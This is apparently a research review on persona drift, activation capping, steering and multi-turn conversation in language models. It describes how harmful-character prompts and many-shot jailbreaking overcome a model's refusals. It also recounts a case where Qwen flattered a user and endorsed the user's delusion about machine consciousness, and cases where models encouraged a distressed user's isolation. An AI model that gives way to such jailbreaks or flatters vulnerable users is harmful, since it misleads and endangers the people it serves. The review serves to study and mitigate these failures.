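Lu and colleagues tested more directly whether distance from the default makes harmful replies more likely. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, then paired each opening with each of 440 harmful requests as the second turn. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful replies in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely complied. Further away, compliance depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

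Because the harmful requests were the same after every opening, the differences must come from the openings. But the openings included an instruction to play a role, which could affect both the position and the later compliance. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a model that drifted without such an instruction would be equally likely to comply.

### Activation capping

Constant steering toward the assistant changes every hidden state, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues propose activation capping, which changes a state only if its position on the axis is below a threshold τ:

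h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state and v is the axis scaled to length one. In the toy example, let the threshold τ be 8. A drifted state (2, 6) is at position 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6, which is 2 below the threshold. The formula adds 2v, or (1.2, 1.6), which moves the state to (3.2, 7.6), at position 8. The part of the state perpendicular to the axis stays the same. The default state, at 8.6, doesn't change, whereas ordinary steering by 2v would move it to 10.6.

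The name is confusing because the formula sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies the method to a different problem, uses "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one.

Capping a single layer was not enough, so the researchers capped eight layers of Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and sixteen of Llama (56 to 71 of 80). They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions across their role-played and default replies. That is also roughly the average position of a default reply, so the cap probably raises many ordinary states slightly as well.

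Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 combinations of a harmful character and a harmful request. Without the cap, the three models gave harmful replies to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the request came without the character. They report that capping reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary of the work gives a figure of roughly 50%. After a 60% reduction, the models would still give harmful replies to about 26% to 35% of the prompts. Capping did not reduce overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly.

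The researchers chose these layers and this threshold because they did best on the same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new prompts. The jailbreaks also assign the character outright, so the tests show that capping makes a model less willing to adopt a harmful role but do not measure its effect on gradual drift. The evidence on gradual drift comes from individual conversations.

### A conversation about machine consciousness

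In one of these, a simulated user discusses AI consciousness with Qwen. At first Qwen hedges, saying it is not aware the way the user is but is also "not just pattern matching". The user rejects the cautious part and insists that something else is happening. As this continues, Qwen's position on the axis falls and its replies become more flattering.

The user then mentions that family members are worried. Qwen replies, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". When the user brings up the family again, Qwen defends the user's theory against the family's doubts and calls the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Qwen's position stays low for the rest of the conversation.

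Lu and colleagues then replayed the user's messages with capping on. This time Qwen discussed consciousness in a more measured way, didn't endorse the delusion, and encouraged healthier behaviour. In two other case studies, where an uncapped model had encouraged a distressed user's isolation, the capped model suggested contact with other people.

The replay shows that capping can change the replies under the same pressure from the user. It can't show how the conversation would have gone with capping, because the user was responding to the uncapped model. A real user who received more careful answers might have calmed down or pushed harder. The falling curve doesn't prove momentum either, since the user's messages became more extreme at the same time.

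### Can one axis stand for a model's character?

Moving a model back along the axis does not always restore its behaviour. Ding and colleagues found that a coding session had lowered Qwen 3 32B's position on Lu and colleagues' published axis. When they steered it back toward the assistant end with increasing strength, its position recovered, but the judge's score dropped by 0.24 points. This is not a direct test of capping, because they steered at one layer instead of capping eight. They also didn't check whether the steering made the text less fluent. Still, the result shows that a monitor could report a normal position while the model's replies remained unusual.

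The axis also varies with the language of the conversation. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using machine-translated prompts. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one (1 means the same direction). Similarities for the other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise cannot explain most of that difference, because two separate extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886.

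Steering toward the assistant still worked outside English. Across nine languages, it reduced the rate at which Qwen clearly helped with harmful requests from 51% to 23%. The cap transfers less well because Qwen's default state in all 30 other languages falls below the threshold that Lu and colleagues set with English text. The cap would therefore alter Qwen's ordinary replies, and a monitor with the same threshold would report drift before the conversation began.

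A low position also doesn't mean that another character has replaced the assistant. Danilov and colleagues gave Gemma four roles, including a dog and a factory robot, and found that many of the assistant's features remained active. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of replies in every role. The roles added an immersed style and their own subject matter to the assistant's traits, whereas characters in stories that Gemma wrote mostly lacked the assistant's traits.

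## How much contrary evidence does it take to change a model's course?

Some of the shifts in character described above appeared after a single step, and others built up over many turns. Bigelow and colleagues propose a formula that predicts how many examples of a behaviour a model has to read before it adopts that behaviour. They treat this as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without changing its parameters. The formula also covers activation steering, so it measures the effects of text and steering on the same scale.

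### From Bayes' rule to a tipping point

Take two rival concepts: c, for example "the speaker is a narcissist", and c′, "the speaker is not". Bayes' rule gives the odds of c against c′ after a text x:

p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first factor is the prior odds, which express how strongly the model favours c before it has read any examples. The second compares how well the two concepts predict the text. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

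log-odds = log prior odds + evidence

Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), so log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the probability of a model giving an answer that fits c equals its belief in c, which lets them test the formula on the model's answers.

The evidence comes from N examples, each a question with a reply that fits c. The researchers assume that a concept loses a fixed amount of log-probability for every reply that doesn't fit it. Here c loses nothing and c′ loses the same amount N times, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N. In measurements it grows more slowly. They therefore let the nth example add only A/n^α, where A is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions gives approximately

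A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1−α)

This discount is an empirical correction. Bayes' rule by itself would give every independent example the same weight.

For steering, they assume that a probe can read c from a hidden state h along a direction d, with log-odds of d · h plus a constant. Steering with strength m replaces h with h + m · d, and

d · (h + m · d) = d · h + m|d|²

The log-odds rise by m|d|² whatever the text contains, which is why the researchers treat steering as a change to the prior. They write a for |d|² and estimate it from the data, since a measured steering vector only approximates the true direction. The full formula is

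log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds without steering, which is negative for a behaviour the model rarely shows. The constant γ sets how much the examples count, and α sets how quickly further examples lose weight.

The paper computes the probability as σ(log-odds) in one equation and as σ(−log-odds) in another, where σ is the sigmoid function. The second version is correct only if σ(z) means 1 / (1 + e^z), as it does in an appendix. With the usual definition, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), examples of a behaviour would make that behaviour less likely. The combined formula above is correct with the usual definition.

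The model switches from c′ to c when the log-odds reach 0. Solving for N gives the tipping point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, N* is 4², or 16 examples. Steering with a·m = +1 reduces it to 3², or 9, and steering with a·m = −1 raises it to 5², or 25. The table shows the probability of the behaviour for these invented values.

| Examples | No steering | Push of +1 | Push of −1 |
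|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 5% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| 36 | 88% | 95% | 73% |
| 64 | 98% | 99% | 95% |

The switch can be much more abrupt than this. With b = −40 and γ = 10, the tipping point without steering is still 16 examples, but the probability rises from 2% at 13 examples to 97% at 19.

### The test on five personas

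Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Each set represents a persona: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. "Yes" fits the persona for half of the statements and "no" for the other half. The chat history contained up to 128 of these questions, each with a reply that fit the persona. They combined 25 history lengths with 29 steering strengths and averaged the model's answers over 100 random histories for each combination.

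They then fitted the formula's four constants (a, b, γ and α) to each dataset, leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time. Predictions for the omitted strengths correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and predicted tipping points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.97 for the probabilities and 0.91 and 0.97 for the tipping points. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, but the formula still predicted its probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. The fit was weaker, at 0.87, for traits that the model readily claims anyway, such as an interest in science.

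These correlations test only whether the formula can fill in missing steering strengths, because every history length was in the data used for fitting. They don't test whether it can predict the effects of long histories from short ones. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, ran that harder test on small models trained on artificial text. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of the points on each learning curve and predicted the rest. Their Bayesian formula had the smallest error, about 5% of the average value, compared with 6% to 11% for the other three.

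When Arora and colleagues fitted the whole curve, however, all four formulas had errors of about 3%. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a model works by Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues' formula also gives every example equal weight, whereas Bigelow and colleagues' formula discounts later examples, and each fits the data from its own study well.

Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula fits average behaviour better than individual answers. If single conversations switched abruptly but at different points, their average would still be a smooth curve, so the tipping point may not predict when a particular conversation will switch.

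### Many-shot jailbreaking

The formula may explain an older finding. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model may abandon its refusals when the prompt contains hundreds of demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour. The demonstrations are invented exchanges, not written by the model, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports tests with up to 256 exchanges. The model still refused after a handful, but beyond a certain number, each increase raised the share of harmful replies.

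On Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, the effect of the examples followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the number of examples had a similar proportional effect. Harmless tasks learned from examples followed the same kind of curve, which suggests that the attack depends on the ordinary ability to learn from examples. This may also be why the attack often needed fewer examples on larger models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also found a power law for Llama-3.1-8B.

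Anthropic also trained a model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack, but the model still gave harmful replies once the prompt contained more examples. In the formula, such training makes b more negative. If b falls from −4 to −6 in the invented example, the tipping point rises from 16 to 36, but a long enough prompt still reaches it. Arora and colleagues found direct support for this by comparing Llama-3.1-8B before and after its safety training. The training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour without making that behaviour harder to learn from examples. Anthropic had more success with checking and modifying the prompt before the model read it, which in one case reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

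### Turning a model back

If the formula also holds for ordinary conversations, a correction may seem to do nothing and then suddenly work. A long one-sided history should also need a stronger correction than a short one, even without a geometric trap in the hidden states. Both are inferences, because Bigelow and colleagues tested only yes/no examples that all supported the same concept, not mixed histories or natural dialogue.

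Their appendix does contain a more general expression for the evidence, which can be applied to a mixed history. With N₊ examples for c, N₋ examples against it and N examples in total, it becomes

evidence = γN^(−α) · (N₊ − N₋)

With the invented values from before and no steering, the probability of a behaviour is 98% after 64 examples of it. Ten counterexamples reduce this only to 91%, but 40 reduce it to 16%. Someone who stopped after ten might conclude that the model could not be corrected. Bringing the probability below 50% takes 10 counterexamples after 36 examples, 27 after 64, and 51 after 100. The model's original reluctance lowers these numbers. If b were 0, it would take more counterexamples than there had been examples.

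### Tests with contradictory evidence

Experiments support parts of this account. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a mathematical function's output from examples. They then gave the models up to 20 examples of a linear function, followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and asked them to predict the quadratic function's output. More linear examples generally led to larger errors. Each additional quadratic example reduced the errors by less than the one before, and the models needed more of them to recover after a long run of linear examples.

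The same pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first. Models that had learned linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest when the switch was to quadratics, while models trained on a random mixture recovered least. None of the models had seen a switch within a sequence during training. Rød and colleagues caution that results from such small models on artificial tasks don't provide quantitative estimates for large language models.

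*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much contrary evidence a belief can withstand in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. A model reads a series of coin-toss results and predicts the next one. It then reads 16 new tosses with a different share of heads and predicts again. If the old and new results influence the new prediction equally, the old belief has a weight of 16 tosses. For an ideal observer, a record of 64 tosses has a weight of 64.

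The weight did not always increase with the length of the record. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next toss, the weight hardly grew beyond 32 tosses, and a record of 64 had a weight of only 17. For Qwen3-8B, the weight was between 3 and 7 at every length from 8 to 64, so a long record was about as easy to overturn as a short one. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was about a third of the record's length, so longer records did need stronger corrections. These results don't refute the formula for personas, because estimating how often a coin lands heads is a different task from choosing between two personas.

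The presentation of the evidence mattered as much as the amount. Sixteen new tosses had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B when they continued on the same line as the old record, but they did when they appeared in a separate segment. Stating the new results as a count moved the models' estimates of the coin's bias about twice as far as listing them. The form of the old evidence mattered just as much. Across the nine models, 64 old tosses had a weight of 20 to 53 when presented as a full record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary of the counts. A chat service that compacts old turns into a summary could therefore make a model easier or harder to redirect. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the totals, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both forms.

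The formula depends on the number of examples and ignores their order, but order affects real models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence at four different positions among neutral items. In four of the models tested, it changed the stated belief more when it came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a language model's conclusion depended on the order of the data, unlike that of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that reaches the same conclusion from the same data in any order. A correction late in a conversation may therefore have less effect than the same information at the start.

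One strong piece of evidence can still outweigh a long history. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of factual questions, with a simulated user who insisted on a wrong answer over several turns. Adding trusted evidence for the right answer raised accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%, even though the user's claims stayed in the history. The evidence came from the benchmark, so it was probably better than what most users could supply. Even so, the number of turns on each side is a poor guide to which side the model will follow.

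In principle, withdrawing a reason, unlike contradicting it, should remove that reason's weight and leave the other evidence unchanged. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this by asking ten open models to choose the candidate who had priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody did. After the models chose a candidate with priority, the user withdrew the priority. The models then chose correctly 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score and the answer had to change, but only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate also had the highest score and should have been kept.

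In these cases the models were too easy to redirect. They may have taken the withdrawal as a sign that their answer was wrong. A short explanation before the answer raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%, and on one of the other three tasks the models did slightly worse when the answer had to change. The results still show that a model that changes its answer after a correction hasn't necessarily weighed the evidence properly.

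Natural text is harder to describe with a formula. In the follow-up study *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model read stories and rate how happy, sad or frightening each one was after every sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, for example when a character fell into a hole and later rescued others. Hidden states predicted the ratings well, and steering shifted them. But the researchers had difficulty modeling the updates directly, because the amount of evidence varies enormously between passages. Messages in a conversation vary too, so nobody can calculate its tipping point without knowing how much each one counts.

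### Is the effect of steering fixed?

The formula assumes that steering stays on while the model reads, and that steering of a given strength always adds the same amount to the log-odds. More text can therefore outweigh the steering but cannot remove its effect. Li and colleagues also intervened just once, at the last few tokens of a coin-toss record, and this changed the prediction as intended. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% for a belief based on real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length left the change in place, so the loss was due to the new evidence.

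Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 40% of the change after an intervention at 16 tokens, compared with 29% for a belief based on real tosses. This might be because most of its layers carry information forward in a running internal state instead of using standard attention, or because it is a newer model.

Even continuous steering has a fixed effect only within limits. Bigelow and colleagues found that very strong steering pushed the answers toward an even split between yes and no, regardless of how many examples the history contained. In one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength. The formula therefore applies only to models that respond to steering, at moderate strengths.

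The reversed steering effect that Lampinen and colleagues observed after the chakras conversation is a more serious problem, because no constant positive value of a can produce it. The two studies used different models and different directions, and the persona histories repeated one format, which may have kept the meaning of the direction stable. In a conversation that changes how a model uses a direction, the value of a would have to vary with the history and could even become negative, so a tipping point calculated from short prompts would be wrong.

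## What redirects a model in mid-conversation, and does it last?

The tipping-point formula assumes that someone can keep adding evidence on one side. In practice, a user whose conversation has gone wrong can send another message, start over or set a standing instruction. A developer can also cut the history or steer the hidden states. Sending another message is the most common remedy, and a large experiment has tested what it can and cannot repair.

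### The same task, whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks from existing tests and split each one into pieces that together contain the same information. In one task, the first piece is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it receives the melting rate would give three hours. The correct answer is five, because melting reduces Jay's gain to 12 snowballs an hour.

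GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task per turn. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries, and ran each task ten times per condition. Scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received the original task in one message, even though a model in the longer conversations could try several times and stop as soon as it was right. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task over just two turns was enough to cause the loss.

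The loss depends on the task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document just as well when they received it two sentences at a time, since a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones. In the snowball problem, a new piece of information changes the whole answer. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, made assumptions about the missing details and then relied too heavily on those answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, which gave them more room for assumptions.

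The researchers also asked whether the models had become less able or just less consistent. They calculated two figures from the ten scores for each task:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. This split is less informative than it looks, because four of the six kinds of task are scored either 0 or 100. On such a task, a model that succeeds in two of ten runs has the same aptitude (100) and unreliability (100) as one that succeeds in eight, so the success rate can drop a long way without any change in aptitude. The result does show that a model often fails a task in one run and solves it in another, which is a good reason to try again.

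Making GPT-4o always choose its most likely next token didn't make it reliable in these conversations, because a small difference in an early turn can change the turns that follow. Its unreliability was still about 30 points, compared with 3 points when it received the whole task at once.

### Recaps and fresh starts

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating the information on four of the tasks. In one, every message repeated all the earlier pieces. In the other, the conversation ran as before, and then a final message restated everything.

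| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss. It contains the same information as the single message with all the pieces, yet scores are 18 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 14 points lower for GPT-4o. The main difference is the earlier conversation, so this gap is a fairly direct estimate of how much the history still lowers performance after a recap. Repeating the pieces in every message helped less, perhaps because it didn't give the model an extra attempt at the end. A recap requires the user to know that there is nothing more to add.

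Laban and colleagues therefore recommend starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. The single-message scores support this, but the researchers did not restart the conversations that had failed. Those conversations probably involved harder tasks, so restarting them might succeed less often than the table suggests. The researchers also suggest asking the model to summarise the requirements and pasting the summary into the new conversation. The summary could include the model's wrong assumptions and present them as the user's requirements. The lists in the experiment did not carry this risk because they came from the original tasks.

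Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models do worse over multiple turns because they misread what the user wants, not because they lack the ability to do the task. Their system, as *SeDT* (2026) describes it, reconstructs a single complete instruction from the conversation history before a model attempts the task. They report that this substantially reduces the loss in performance for a range of models.

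Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using each model's answers to tasks given in one message as examples of how to answer the same tasks given in pieces. Afterward, the models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, so having a conversation in the context does not inevitably cause the loss.

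### Do newer models still get lost?

Newer models still lose performance, but apparently somewhat less. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in February 2026 that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33% in a rerun with newer models. Some lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. Laban suspects that losses are larger in real use, because the simulated users don't change their minds as real users do.

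*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the comparison with five models. Scores fell by 13.7 points for Luna, 16.4 for Grok, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek and 22.4 for Qwen. These drops are not directly comparable with the original ones. The newer test seems to be milder, since GPT-4o's average score across the six tasks fell by about 28 points in the original study. Within the newer test, Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o. The models that did best when given the whole task did not always lose the least.

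The simulated user may affect the results as much as the model does. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applies the method to questions about retrieved documents, tells the simulated user to be "inherently lazy" and to reveal one piece of information at a time. A real person would often object to a wrong answer.

*ToolTurns* (2026) uses a different kind of conversation, in which an agent completes one request with software tools and then receives two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Its score was lowest on the first follow-up, so performance did not decline steadily with length. The judge also had no access to the results of tools the agent had used for earlier requests, so it may have marked correct answers as unsupported. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the conversation history itself lowered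 the score.

### Standing instructions

Users and developers often want to change how a model writes for the rest of a conversation, for example by asking it to keep its answers short. *DIAL* (2026) tested how long such an instruction lasts. Gemma-2-9B received ten separate requests in each conversation and had to work a given concept into every reply. Two other models rated how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

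Restating the instruction in every user message prevented most of the decline in the concept score. When the instruction appeared only in the first message, the score fell from 1.44 for the first reply to 0.64 for the second and 0.20 for the tenth, about the same as without any instruction (0.16). When it appeared in every message, the tenth reply still scored 1.27.

Much of the drop came at the second reply. Gemma may have reasonably taken the instruction to apply only to the request that came with it. Instructions in a system message seem to last longer. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues ran a 20-turn test with a system message telling Qwen3-8B to focus on a concept "throughout your responses". The concept was present in 91% of replies at the start and 71% at the end. The follow-up questions also referred back to earlier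 replies, which already contained the concept, and this may have helped it persist.

*DIAL* itself is a small network that reads an instruction and edits the model's hidden states accordingly at every token. In training, it learned to imitate the model's own predictions at an adjustable strength α:

new probability ∝ (probability without the instruction)^(1−α) × (probability with it)^α

Suppose there are only two possible next words, and the instruction raises the probability of one from 10% to 30%. With α = 1, its probability stays at 30%. With α = 2, the formula gives 0.3²/0.1 = 0.90 for this word and 0.7²/0.9 = 0.54 for the other. Dividing 0.90 by the sum of the two raises the first word's probability to 62%.

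With α = 2 and no instruction in the text, the concept score was 1.55 for the first reply, 1.13 for the second and 0.69 for the tenth. The effect lasted much better than that of a single instruction, but not as well as that of an instruction in every message. Combining *DIAL* with a repeated instruction worked best and scored 1.62 on the tenth reply.

The edit weakens over a conversation even though it is applied to every token. The network that makes the edits was trained only on single replies, and its edits depend on the model's hidden states, which change as the history grows. Adding one to four unrelated earlier turns to half of the training examples removed most of the decline. The overall score, which combines ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance, then stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten replies. With the original training, it ended at 0.75. The new training took 12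 hours instead of 4 on one high-end processor.

### Steering over twenty turns

Most activation steering adds the same direction throughout a conversation. Xenos and colleagues compared several ways of finding that direction. For each method, they ran 30 conversations with Qwen3-8B, covering five concepts such as islands or mathematical operations. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and they counted replies that scored at least 1. The table shows averages for the first three and the last three turns.

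| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or instruction | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |
| System message | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Contrastive covariance | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |

The joint score for the difference of means falls from 36% to 10% because the text breaks down into repetition, even though the concept appears about as often at the end as at the beginning. With the system message, the replies remain fluent but the concept fades. The joint score doesn't distinguish between these problems, although a fading instruction needs to be restated and steering that damages the text probably needs to be weaker or more precise.

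Contrastive covariance steering is meant to isolate the concept being steered. The difference between two means includes anything that happens to distinguish the two sets of texts, such as their style or length. Suppose hidden states have two entries, the first reflecting fishing and the second reflecting whether the text is a story, and texts about fishing differ from the average by (3, 4). A push along (3, 4) makes replies more story-like as well as more about fishing. If texts about other concepts vary even more in the second entry, the method removes that entry, leaving (3, 0). In a single-turn test, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of the examples for a concept from one topic. The score of an unfiltered direction fell by 46%, compared with 12% for the filtered one.

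The method's final joint score was 80%, compared with 71% for the system message, but the comparison covers only five concepts. The two also fail in different ways, since the steered replies had become less fluent and the replies given under the system message hadn't. The fluency ratings are rough, though. On single replies, the judge's fluency scores correlated at only 0.19 with human ratings, partly because the human raters gave most replies full marks.

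The simpler method, difference of means, collapsed partly because of how the researchers set it up. They chose each method's strength using the first turn alone, and even on that turn difference of means produced fluent text only 65% of the time. The model also always chose its most likely next token, which makes repetition loops more common. Weaker steering might have lasted longer, although the concept would probably have appeared less often.

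### Steering against an instruction

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered a model toward honesty when a system message told it to hide its mistakes, and toward compassion when the message told it to be dismissive toward people in distress. They ran 20 five-turn conversations for honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations for compassion, with Llama-3.3-70B as the main model.

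The experiments compared a fixed push with two methods that, somewhat like activation capping, act only on tokens below a threshold. One method moves these tokens to a target position along the direction, and the other reflects them across the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 5 and three tokens are at 2, 4 and 6, a simple reflection moves the first to 8 and the second to 6, and leaves the third alone. A fixed push of 3 would move all three, to 5, 7 and 9. The reflections in the experiments were three or four times as strong as the one in this example.

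All three methods kept the model honest or compassionate throughout the conversations, but their side effects differed. In the compassion test, the text became less coherent over the ten turns with the fixed push but not with the other two methods. Within single replies, the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed push and stayed stable with reflection. The model also repeated the most text from earlier turns with the fixed push. Conversations without steering became more repetitive too, but less than those with the fixed push.

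The fixed push used nearly the same direction as a difference of means would have given, but held up much better here than in the test by Xenos and colleagues. Herbster and colleagues chose strengths that kept the text at least about 90% as coherent as normal. They also used a model about nine times larger, partly random word choice, and shorter conversations. Any of these could explain the difference, so a collapse like the one in Qwen3-8B isn't inevitable.

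Steering did not noticeably slow the model down, but it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama scored 82.2% without steering. Honesty steering lowered this by 13 points with the fixed push. With the method that moves tokens to a target, the drop was 16 points, because many ordinary tokens fell below that method's threshold. Reflection lowered the score by only about 3 points. Developers also have to search for a suitable layer in each new model. The best layer was about a third of the way through Llama but halfway through Qwen3.6-27B.

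In all of these tests, steering began with the first reply, so the tests measure whether steering can maintain a behaviour, not whether it can change a behaviour the model has kept up for twenty turns.

### How steering becomes part of the history

A steered reply affects later ones in two ways. First, its text enters the conversation history, so if steering makes the model repeat a phrase, the model can copy that phrase in the next turn. Conversational inertia then favours further repetition, while steering continues to act on the new tokens. Second, steering at one layer alters the hidden states in every later layer, which changes the keys and values the model computes from them and stores. Later tokens attend to these altered keys and values and are also steered directly.

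Steering is an exception to the rule that the model could recompute everything in the cache from the transcript. If a developer switches steering off but keeps the cache, the altered keys and values remain. Reprocessing the transcript without steering would replace them with ones computed from the text alone.

Herbster and colleagues' single-turn results suggest that the stored keys and values matter a lot. With the fixed push, Llama's honesty score rose from 24 to 75 when they steered every token, including those of the system message and the question, but only to 38 when they steered the reply alone. Except for the last one, the tokens before the reply can influence it only through their keys and values, so a large part of the effect must have come through them. It is still unknown how much of the repetition comes from the stored keys and values and how much from the text. Xenos and colleagues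 kept the cache throughout and did not try reprocessing the transcript.

### Cutting the history

A developer can also remove the text that keeps the model on its course. In the agent experiments by Wan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had a higher average score with only its last six rounds (64.9) than with its full history. The average rose to 68.9 when the program instead let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it to one. Keeping summaries of the removed text did not help on average (68.8), so Wan and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from removing the agent's earlier replies.

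Average scores hide what an agent loses when its history is cut or summarized. On the household and shopping tasks where GPT-4o-mini benefited from its full history, neither periodic cuts nor summaries worked as well as keeping all of it. In a research task that required many web searches, an agent that kept only summaries after each cut answered before its step limit in 64% of cases, but averaged 37% on those answers. An agent that kept its last six rounds and no summary answered before the limit in 31% of cases and averaged 61%. Their overall scores were similar, at 27.7% and 29.3%. The summaries seem to have led the first agent to answer without the details it needed.

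Cutting earlier turns is riskier in a conversation with a user, because those turns may contain the user's requirements. A summary can keep those requirements, but it may also keep the problem, as when character drift survived compaction in coding sessions.

The method also affects how much computation is needed. If a program always keeps the last six rounds, the beginning of the text changes every turn and the model has to process all of it again. If the program makes large cuts occasionally instead, it can reuse the cache between cuts. Each summary requires extra computation by a model.

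The table lists what the experiments measured for each remedy. The models and tasks differ, so it cannot rank the remedies.

| Means | Access needed | Measured effect and durability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final recap | User | GPT-4o's score rises from 59 to 77; later replies untested | User must know every requirement |
| New conversation with the full task | User | GPT-4o scores 91; later replies untested | Loses everything the user doesn't restate |
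| Instruction in one user message | User | Concept score falls from 1.44 to 0.20 in 10 turns | Almost none |
| Instruction in every user message | User | Concept score is 1.27 after 10 turns | Longer input |
| System message | Developer | Concept falls from 91% to 71% of replies in 20 turns; fluency stays at 100% | Almost none |
| Difference-of-means steering | Hidden states | Concept stays at about 50% for 20 turns; fluency falls from 65% to 13% | Repetitive text |
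| Contrastive covariance steering | Hidden states | Concept rises from 95% to 98% in 20 turns; fluency falls from 98% to 83% | Needs examples of many concepts |
| Steering by reflection | Hidden states | Honesty lasts for 5 turns and compassion for 10, with little added repetition | Search for a layer; about 3 points on MMLU |
| Periodic cuts to the history | Developer | Qwen3-8B's average score as an agent is 69, compared with 54 | Loses useful information |

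## What happens inside a model during a multi-turn jailbreak?

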